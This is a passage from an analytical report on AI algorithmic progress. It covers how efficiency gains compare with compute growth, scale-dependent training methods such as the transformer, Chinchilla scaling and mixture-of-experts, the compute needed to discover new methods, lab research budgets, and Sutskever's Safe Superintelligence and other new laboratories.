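The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the role of compute. The best early model in the comparison is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4. The best late model is GPT-4.5, which used 3 to 30 times as much compute as GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, 5,000-fold growth in compute is about four times as large as a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. Measured from GPT-4 instead, the growth in compute is between about half and 1.7 times as large as that gain. Compute was still important at the frontier, but the data don't show that it accounted for nearly all the progress.

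Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation is deliberate, since a model tuned for exams will do better on them. The variation also means that a trend based on a handful of models could reflect the choice of models more than any change in methods.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by an average factor of 13 a year. The factor was 75 a year when a level was new and 4.7 two years later. For example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 and 0.04 cents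 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. They suggest that efficiency doesn't explain all of the early fall, because companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition brings the price down.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices for 3,208 models and reached a very different answer. After adjustment for quality, prices fell by a factor of only about 2 a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token dropped. Zhu's rate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly factor by about 1.6, although the ranking of models stayed almost the same.

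Both results can be right. Buyers save a lot if they always switch to the cheapest model that can do a fixed task, but they may save nothing if they pay for whichever good model is current and let it reason at length.

### A hundredfold increase in two years

Suppose the next breakthrough needs 100 times today's effective compute, and a developer wants to reach it in two years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as hardware becomes 1.5 times better, investment grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. At that rate, effective compute would grow 100-fold in two years, so the assumption isn't extreme.

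If algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold a year, it contributes a factor of 9 over two years, and training compute has to supply the remaining factor of about 11 (100/9). If efficiency rises 10-fold a year, it contributes the whole factor of 100. The table assumes that the developer's last model took 1e26 FLOP and uses the rental prices from the start of the report.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over two years | Extra training compute needed | Final run | Rental cost |
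|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 25 times | 2.5e27 FLOP | $2.6 billion |
| 3 times | 9 | 11 times | 1.1e27 FLOP | $1.2 billion |
| 6 times | 36 | 2.8 times | 2.8e26 FLOP | $290 million |
| 10 times | 100 | none | 1e26 FLOP | $105 million |

Every row lies within Epoch AI's 80% interval, so the efficiency rate isn't known precisely enough for a forecaster to be sure whether the next breakthrough will take much more compute.

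Even in the slowest row, developers would not need to increase training compute faster than they do now. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 25. But the company would have to be able to pay for a run of that size.

This calculation should use the rate for new frontier models. Scher's rate of 60 times a year would imply that the breakthrough needs 36 times less training compute than today's best model, but part of that 60 comes from learning from existing models. A rate between 3 and 10 times a year is more reasonable, and the lower half of that range is a safer assumption for a developer that can't enlarge its training runs.

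Figures from inside the laboratories may be too high for such a developer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Training the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 1e26 FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But some of the new methods work better in larger runs, so the gain at 1e25 FLOP might be only 2.5-fold.

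If better methods cut the compute required by a factor of 3.3 each year, the company will still need 9 times more training compute after two years. If the yearly factor is 2.5, it will need 16 times more. The company can use the 3.3 figure if it keeps enlarging its training runs, but the 2.5 figure applies if its training compute is stuck at 1e25.

### Why cheaper training need not reduce spending

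When training becomes three times as efficient, a developer can build the same model for a third of the cost, or spend as much as before and get three times the effective compute. In an example from Amodei that Byrnes quotes, a method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of a model that scores 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of one that scores 60% from $100 million to $50 million. A company that has already budgeted $100 million and has rivals close behind is likely to spend all of it and aim for more than 60%.

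More efficient training may not change how much a developer should spend on it. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a developer another $1 billion in revenue. Making a $200 million run 10% larger costs $20 million and brings in about $41 million, so it is worth doing. Making a $600 million run 10% larger costs $60 million and still brings in about $41 million, so it isn't. The best budget is about $430 million. If training becomes three times as efficient, revenue rises by almost $500 million, but another 10% of compute still brings in about $41 million, so the best budget stays the same.

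Spending rises if better models open larger markets. For example, if the value of a tenfold increase rose to $2 billion, the best budget would double. Spending also rises if most customers choose the best model, because a developer that falls slightly behind could lose much of its revenue. If customers were satisfied with the models they already had, efficiency would reduce spending.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year, even as efficiency also improved several-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cost of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell quickly, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because people tested larger models that reasoned for longer.

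An efficiency gain that everyone shares leaves the ratio between developers unchanged. If one company can use 1e27 FLOP and another 1e26, a method that triples efficiency gives them 3e27 and 3e26 of effective compute. The smaller company can now build models it couldn't build before, but the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute. To close the gap, the smaller company needs a method that the larger one doesn't have, or one that helps small runs more than large ones.

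## Why some improvements appear only in very large training runs

The largest known improvements in training methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs. A company with ten times the compute of a rival therefore gains more from them, so they have not helped smaller companies close the gap. In the formula for effective compute, E = C × A, these scale-dependent gains make the efficiency of training methods (A) grow with the amount of compute used (C).

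### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 25% with an old training method and by 30% with a new one, and that both methods reach the same loss at 1e20 FLOP. The last column shows how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one's loss.

| Training compute | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Gain from the new method |
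|---|---|---|---|
| 1e19 FLOP | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.6 times |
| 1e20 FLOP | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 times |
| 1e21 FLOP | 0.375 | 0.350 | 1.7 times |
| 1e23 FLOP | 0.211 | 0.172 | 5.2 times |
| 1e24 FLOP | 0.158 | 0.120 | 9.1 times |
| 1e25 FLOP | 0.119 | 0.084 | 16 times |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 1e19 FLOP would reject it, and one who tested it only at 1e20 would see no difference. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the results of the two methods form straight lines that cross at 1e20 and then move apart. If the improvement did not depend on scale, the lines would be parallel, and one small training run would be enough to show its value at every size.

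If one developer can train with 1e25 FLOP and a rival with 1e24, and both adopt the new method, the rival's training becomes 9 times as efficient and the leader's becomes 16 times as efficient. The leader's advantage in effective compute therefore grows from 10-fold to about 17-fold, even if the rival invented the method. A university group that invented the method but had only 1e21 FLOP would get a 1.7-fold gain, which it might not notice.

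A small laboratory can improve its chances by testing a method at several sizes and comparing the slopes. But the slopes differ by only five percentage points per tenfold increase, and badly chosen settings could easily hide that difference. The laboratory also has to assume that both lines stay straight beyond its largest run.

### Tracing past gains to particular inventions

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to individual inventions. They began with ablation experiments, which measure how much worse a system gets when one part is removed or replaced. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one modern component at a time for its older equivalent and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

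Most of the components made little difference. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, made it 1.17 times as efficient. Changes to the schedule that controls how fast the parameters change improved efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gains came from a better optimizer and from moving the step that keeps the network's values in a stable range, and each was less than twofold.

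The gains also overlapped. The separately measured gains from four changes multiply to about 3.5 times, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the transformer became only 1.33 times less efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore probably overestimate the total.

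The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading text networks before the transformer, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM carries forward a running summary of what it has read. These curves fit the best results:

transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

A tenfold increase in training compute cut the transformer's reducible loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at roughly 3e16 FLOP. The four later changes to the transformer hardly affected how quickly its loss fell as compute increased.

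The other change whose benefit depended strongly on scale was the Chinchilla correction. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but 1.9 times the text. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute this rule wasted, without training any models. Correcting the rule makes training almost no more compute-efficient at 1e20 FLOP, but 3.4 times as efficient at 1e22 and 9.4 times at 2e23. They used the formula's original constants, and the corrected constants would roughly halve the last figure.

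Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs. This may be why it lasted two years.

Gundlach and colleagues extended all these results to 2e23 FLOP, their trend line's estimate of the compute frontier in 2025. Because the gains multiply, the table uses logarithms to show each change's share of the total.

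| Change | Gain at 2e23 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 846 times | 68% |
| Chinchilla correction | almost 10 times | 23% |
| Mixture-of-experts | about 2 times | 7% |
| Four smaller changes to the transformer | 1.3 times | 3% |
| All together | 21,400 times | |

For the shorter period ending in 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. The remaining factor of about three would come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and everything else.

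### Compute growth that looks like better methods

Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but the same methods. Its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most of the measured progress in methods may come from growth in compute rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. They also think this progress has helped the builders of large models more than smaller developers.

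Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

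### How far to trust the extrapolation

In the published curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it rises from 6-fold at 1e15 FLOP to roughly 10,000-fold at 2e23 FLOP, and mixture-of-experts doubles it to about 20,000-fold. Almost all of this result therefore depends on the difference in slope between the transformer and LSTM curves.

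The researchers measured those slopes in tiny runs. A single H100 could finish a run of 1e15 FLOP in under three seconds and one of 1e17 FLOP in about four minutes. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 1e17 FLOP. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the strength of scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

Over such a distance, small errors in the slopes can greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this using a central estimate of a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023, lower than their 6,930-fold estimate. When they changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction and kept the loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every version. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of which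 changes mattered than of how large the gains were.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Its recommended settings included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, an improvement that would otherwise take about eight times the compute, according to the fitted curve. The researchers caught this problem, but they could have missed others, since far fewer people have spent years learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers. The experiments also used a single-layer LSTM, which worked best at small sizes, but people would probably have chosen a different design for a training run of 2e23 FLOP.

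Older results offer a rough check on the curves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores and training compute in the original transformer paper to estimate that the transformer was 20 to 50 times as efficient as earlier translation systems. Forethought reports that the curves imply an advantage of about 91 times at 2017 levels of compute. The two figures come from different tasks and compare the transformer with different networks, so they needn't match. They are close enough to make the slopes plausible up to that scale, but they don't test the slopes over the remaining four or so orders of magnitude.

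For mixture-of-experts, the constant factor of two may be too low. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP. The estimates are inconsistent, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

The experiments also left out data quality, which *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* considers the larger source of gains. Loss depends on the text a researcher tests with, so it is a poor way to compare datasets. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the efficiency of most common web datasets differed by at most a factor of three, though the study's own dataset was ten times as efficient. Some data improvements may favour small developers. Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering text helps when compute is low, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

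Reinforcement learning (RL) falls outside the period they studied. Forethought thinks the efficiency gain from RL probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed occasionally before anyone can reward its successes, and RL on small models levels off much earlier. The chess experiments described earlier fit this view, since RL compute improved models more when they had more pretraining. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

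### Who can use a scale-dependent method

Sanderson and colleagues sorted methods by whether they expected them to help at every size or mainly in large runs, then tried several on small versions of GPT-2. Three of the methods expected to help at every size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, although one of them, FlashAttention, saves chip time rather than operations. The methods expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

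In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) concludes from this and the history of the field that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson writes that scale-dependent methods may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. One such method is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only when models grew.

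A commenter on the forum version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* replied that the three largest advances on the team's list all began at tiny scale, and that the experiments could not show whether gains depend on compute. Josephson acknowledges that the classification is based partly on a reading of the literature, because the team did not test the methods across a wide range of sizes.

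The commenter is right that inventing a method can take little compute. The transformer already had a large advantage in its first paper, in runs that used eight chips. Compute mattered more for getting the rest of the gain and for finding out which promising ideas would keep working at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A small laboratory can therefore waste effort on the wrong method as well as overlook the right one.

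The amount of compute a developer needs to benefit from an improvement depends on the method, and that compute gets cheaper over time. Sanderson and colleagues think mixture-of-experts helps most above about 1e23 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took three times that much in 2020, but at the rental prices used earlier, 1e23 FLOP now costs about $100,000. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts in DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at those prices. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 31 million chip-hours on more powerful chips and performed no better. The models differ in other ways, so mixture-of-experts doesn't explain the whole saving, but a developer didn't need the largest budget to benefit from it.

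Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method also becomes easier to notice as everyone's compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by enough for researchers to notice. A leader's private knowledge of such a method should therefore lose value once its rivals can test at the size where the benefit appears. The leader keeps an advantage only if it finds more methods whose benefits appear at sizes its rivals still can't reach.

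### Davidson's downscaling test

Scale-dependence distorts comparisons most when the methods being compared are many years apart. In November 2026 Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that AI companies probably measure their gains every few months, so their figures would be only slightly distorted. Davidson was asking whether AI could speed up its own development without more compute, but the argument applies to any developer whose compute has stopped growing.

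In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that mixture-of-experts gives only a 1.1-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP but a 4-fold gain at 1e25. A forecaster who credits the method with the full 4-fold gain is also counting the effect of the compute that developers added after its discovery.

A company can reduce this error by comparing successive models. In Davidson's earlier example, a company triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026. It uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to work out how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model, which gives the 3.3-fold gain.

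To find the lower figure of 2.5, the company also trains a model with its 2026 methods but only its 2025 compute, then uses the same curve to see how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the larger training run.

A one-year comparison helps because the 2025 methods already include the transformer and mixture-of-experts, so the growing advantage of these two designs over older ones no longer counts as new progress. Only methods added during the year can distort the result, and compute has only tripled in that time.

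The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggest how large the distortion could be. Tripling compute increased the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 1.5-fold. If all of the company's new methods depended on scale that much, the gain at constant compute would be about 2.2, not far below Davidson's 2.5. By contrast, growth in compute between 2017 and 2025 inflated the measured gain by a factor of almost 140.

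Davidson is probably right that a recent one-year figure isn't wildly wrong, but the error compounds when a forecaster extends that figure over several years.

### The measurements that would settle it

Outsiders can't run this test because it requires the full training methods behind two successive frontier models. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argues for releasing data that only the companies have. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about whether AI research could become self-accelerating came more from the rate of efficiency progress than from all other inputs combined. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic don't supply the missing data, because they don't show how the same methods perform at different amounts of compute.

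The most useful evidence would be a grid of training runs. A company could take its methods from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and train a model with each set at 1e22, 1e23, 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP. At the earlier rental prices, all twelve runs would cost about $35 million, and a large developer probably has many of the results already. To separate gains from methods and gains from data, it would also need to test new methods with old data and old methods with new data. To include RL, it would have to compare the finished models on capability tests as well as on pretraining loss.

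If the 2026 methods were three times as efficient as the 2025 ones at every training size, a small developer that learned them would benefit as much as the leader. But if the gain were 1.5-fold for a small developer training at 1e22 FLOP and 6-fold for a leader training at 1e25, sharing the methods would quadruple the leader's advantage in effective compute.

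## How much compute it takes to discover a new method

A laboratory that can't afford a very large training run may still discover the method that makes the run worthwhile. Judging by published papers, the first demonstration of a new training method costs little, sometimes less than $100 at today's prices. Yet AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on experiments, and whether a small laboratory could make the next discovery depends on what that money is for.

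### Thirty-six methods behind two models

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected the most direct evidence in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. Both companies described their training in unusual detail and cited the papers they had borrowed from. Every method on the list therefore proved useful to at least one leading open-weight model, which isn't true of every method from a famous paper.

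For each method, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

The table shows eight of the methods. The last column converts the FLOP into dollars at the H100 rental prices used earlier.

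| Method | Date | Compute for the paper's experiments | Rental cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0e19 FLOP | $40 |
| AdamW, an optimizer | November 2017 | 1.8e19 FLOP | $20 |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to encode word order | February 2021 | 9.6e19 FLOP | $100 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | 1.1e23 FLOP | $110,000 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2e20 FLOP | $650 |
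| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | January 2024 | 1.2e23 FLOP | $125,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens at once | April 2024 | 3.9e23 FLOP | $400,000 |
| A simpler way to share work among experts | August 2024 | 2.8e21 FLOP | $2,900 |

Of the 36 methods, multi-token prediction took the most compute. Together, the 36 took about 1.5e24 FLOP, or roughly a million H100 chip-hours, little more than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run took.

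Discovering nine of the methods took almost no FLOP. Most of these perform the same calculation faster or spread it across more chips, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Work on one 2021 method for splitting a model among chips took very few operations in total but used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

### What eight chips would have been enough for

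Barnett examined whether governments could slow progress in methods by limiting researchers' compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, about 2e21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the methods studied, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

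The two limits differ more than they seem to, because eight H100s could match GPT-2's training compute in about a week and perform about 1e23 FLOP in a year. Only seven of the 36 methods took more than 1e23 FLOP. A group with eight H100s could therefore have repeated the published experiments for most of the methods, spending up to about a year on each, if the chips had enough memory and the method didn't specifically concern large clusters.

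The result for eight chips is also based on incomplete data. Only 23 of the methods have a hardware figure, and 13 of those fit within eight H100s. Nine of the eleven methods that took more than 5e22 FLOP have no hardware figure, so the comparison leaves out most of the research that used the most compute.

Barnett credits 29 of the 36 methods to industry and 7 to academia, even though the experiments needed little compute. Part of the imbalance arises because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, developed 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3. Companies also employ many of the best researchers and know which problems arise in large training runs. A small laboratory would need similar researchers and knowledge as well as the chips.

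### Discovery compute grows more slowly than training compute

Excluding the nine methods that used almost no compute, Barnett found that the compute used to discover a new method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a frontier run would use about 3,100 times as much compute after five years. The compute needed to discover a typical new method would grow only about 100-fold over the same period, so as a share of a frontier run it would fall by a factor of about 30.

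Rising compute requirements are a problem for a group with a fixed budget. The eight methods from 2024 on the list used a median of 1.2e23 FLOP, which would cost about $130,000 today. If Barnett's trend continues, the median in 2028 would be 1e24 FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That would cost about $1 million per method at current prices, which is a lot for a university group but which a start-up with a billion dollars could easily afford.

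The trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, rather than how much they needed. Groups with more hardware ran larger experiments, and Barnett expects that researchers short of chips would run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones sooner. The August 2024 method in the table used about 2% of that year's median. If frontier training runs stopped growing, experiments might well stop growing too, so discovery would not necessarily come to need more compute than training.

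### What the papers leave out

Papers report the experiments that worked. If researchers tried 20 failed ideas for each of the 36 methods, and each failure took as much compute as the method itself, the total would rise from 1.5e24 to about 3e25 FLOP, or $33 million at today's prices. Nobody knows how many failures there were, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

Barnett's figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because they could have used less.

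The figures also leave out much of the testing at larger scale. For example, Barnett's estimate of 1.05e23 FLOP for discovering the Chinchilla scaling laws is too small to include Chinchilla itself, which took 5.9e23 FLOP to train. Including it would raise the estimate more than sixfold. DeepMind could have proposed the scaling laws after the smaller runs, but the case for them was much more convincing once Chinchilla had outperformed a model four times its size.

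Barnett also doesn't count the compute used for the earlier papers that each paper builds on. The catalogue covers only what Meta and DeepSeek disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have found methods that work only in runs larger than any in these papers.

Finally, Barnett's study covers only pretraining. In 2025 Barnett thought that experiments on later training stages might need less compute because those stages were still small, but warned that this could change. Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning (RL), published later that year, used at least $600,000 of chip time at $1.50 an hour, more than the most expensive of Barnett's 36 methods. It compared a broad range of recipes rather than inventing a single method, but a laboratory looking for a better way to do RL would have to make many such comparisons.

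### Methods that show up in small models

The small GPT-2 experiments also show which known methods a researcher could have recognised in a small model. Sanderson and colleagues, who ran them, call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every size and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in larger runs.

The researchers tested models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time to a plain version. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the number of training steps the plain model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. A gain of 2 means the modified model needed half as many steps.

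| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues expected the first three methods to be compute-independent and the last two to be compute-dependent. Training the plain version of the larger model took only about eight hours, so a small group could easily have noticed layer normalization, which keeps the values inside the network in a stable range. The same group would have rejected sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens.

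The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The researchers tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and they stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although full training takes about 600,000. Still, the result casts some doubt on the label "compute-independent" and on the hope that a large gain in a tiny model will carry over to frontier models.

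The figures for sparse attention also look too low. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, well below the plain model's 3.54, so by the researchers' definition its gain should be above 1, not 0.96. The figures for multi-query attention have the same problem to a smaller degree. If the losses are right, both methods had already begun to help at 110 million parameters, and a researcher with slightly more compute would have spotted them.

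Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it. In their review of earlier papers, each method that helps at every model size made training less than twice as efficient, while they credit mixture-of-experts with a 7- to 11-fold gain. A lab limited to small models could keep finding improvements but would probably miss some of the largest ones.

### Where research budgets go

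Large developers spend a surprising amount on research compute, given how little it seems to cost to demonstrate a new method. At today's rental prices, the published experiments behind all of Barnett's methods would cost about $1.6 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute besides the final runs of released models, which accounted for only about a tenth of the total.

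The OpenAI figure is an estimate based on uncertain numbers. Epoch AI relied on press reports that OpenAI had told investors its 2024 compute costs were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion, and combined it with the training cost because OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates the two. The investor documents dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

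GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of the final runs. With the high estimates for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, it would have cost about $1.2 billion. That is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

Some of the remaining money paid for things other than discovery, such as artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Much of the rest probably went on finding out which ideas work at scale. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas at 1e21 FLOP each, for a total of about $105,000, and ten look promising. Testing all ten at 1e25 FLOP each would cost $105 million, a thousand times as much as the original search. If the laboratory first tests the ten at 1e23 FLOP each, for a total of about $1 million, and only three still look promising, testing those three at 1e25 FLOP each would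 cost $32 million.

A new method can therefore take little compute to discover even when the research programme takes a lot. The papers report the first test of an idea, while the budgets also cover later, larger tests of many ideas, most of which fail. A small team could compete by judging well which ideas to drop early, since this can save a lot of compute.

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip much of this testing and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. Their data support this only weakly. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, including about $32 million on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, including about $27 million on final runs, a share close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, so its higher share may have more to do with its products than with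 being behind the frontier. Both companies could learn from others, but they still spent most of their compute money on work other than final runs.

Compute budgets have grown since. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's research and development compute cost about $4.1 billion in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, but if only a tenth went to experiments, OpenAI would spend as much on them as it spent on all its research and training compute in 2024.

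### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever has made the best-known case that ideas matter more than these budgets suggest. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with another age of research beginning in 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

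During the age of scaling, companies could reliably improve their models by adding data, parameters and compute. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises Ilya Sutskever's view that this still brings progress but is unlikely to repeat the fundamental leaps of the past decade. He thinks one of the main problems is that models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. If so, someone has to find a different way for models to learn.

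Sutskever also argued that there are now more companies than ideas, because the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing. He said compute used to be the bottleneck, but laboratories now have enough to test most ideas. He pointed to AlexNet and the transformer, which needed only a handful of chips. Barnett's catalogue supports him on this point.

One objection is that an idea that works on a few chips still has to be shown to work at scale, and that this is the expensive part. In the interview, Sutskever accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, and claimed only that research doesn't need the largest amount in the world. The disagreement is about how large a test has to be before it is convincing. Hundreds of organisations can take part if 1e23 FLOP is enough, but at 1e25 each test costs about $10 million, and a laboratory needs to run many of them.

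Developments in the year since the interview only partly support his argument. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend on the ECI, so the existing approach was not close to exhausted. But better methods seem to have contributed more to these gains than larger runs did, as one would expect in an age of research. The companies that found those methods already had some of the largest research budgets, so their success doesn't support the case for small laboratories.

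### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It planned to do research and sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts its funding at about $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. The Nvidia figure comes from press reports, and neither company has disclosed the amount. SSI has roughly 50 employees.

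Eight months after the interview, SSI sought much more compute. Nvidia's investment and access to its newest chips are supposed to increase SSI's compute tenfold. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This is consistent with what Sutskever had said, since he never claimed that the final system would need little compute. But the deal suggests that SSI's earlier compute was enough to find something its founders believed in, but not enough to prove it or turn it into a leading model.

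Outsiders can't tell whether they are right. Nvidia (2026) says it invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. That is some evidence that the work is serious, but Nvidia also gains when a well-known laboratory decides it needs more chips.

In August 2026 an investor said on a podcast that SSI would release its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, then said he had tried a new model that would be the year's most important release, and people guessed it was SSI's. By 25 November SSI had not released a model, paper or demonstration. In August FutureSearch had given SSI a 38% chance of announcing anything in 2026, and it later cut this to 3%.

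### The other new laboratories

Investors have funded several other laboratories led by well-known researchers. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) compares six, including SSI, and forecasts when each will first have a frontier model, which it generally defines as one of the top five on a recognised index. The table lists all but Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research and began only in August 2026.

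| Laboratory and founder | Funds raised | Compute | Released models | Median forecast for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | tenfold increase planned | none | April 2031 |
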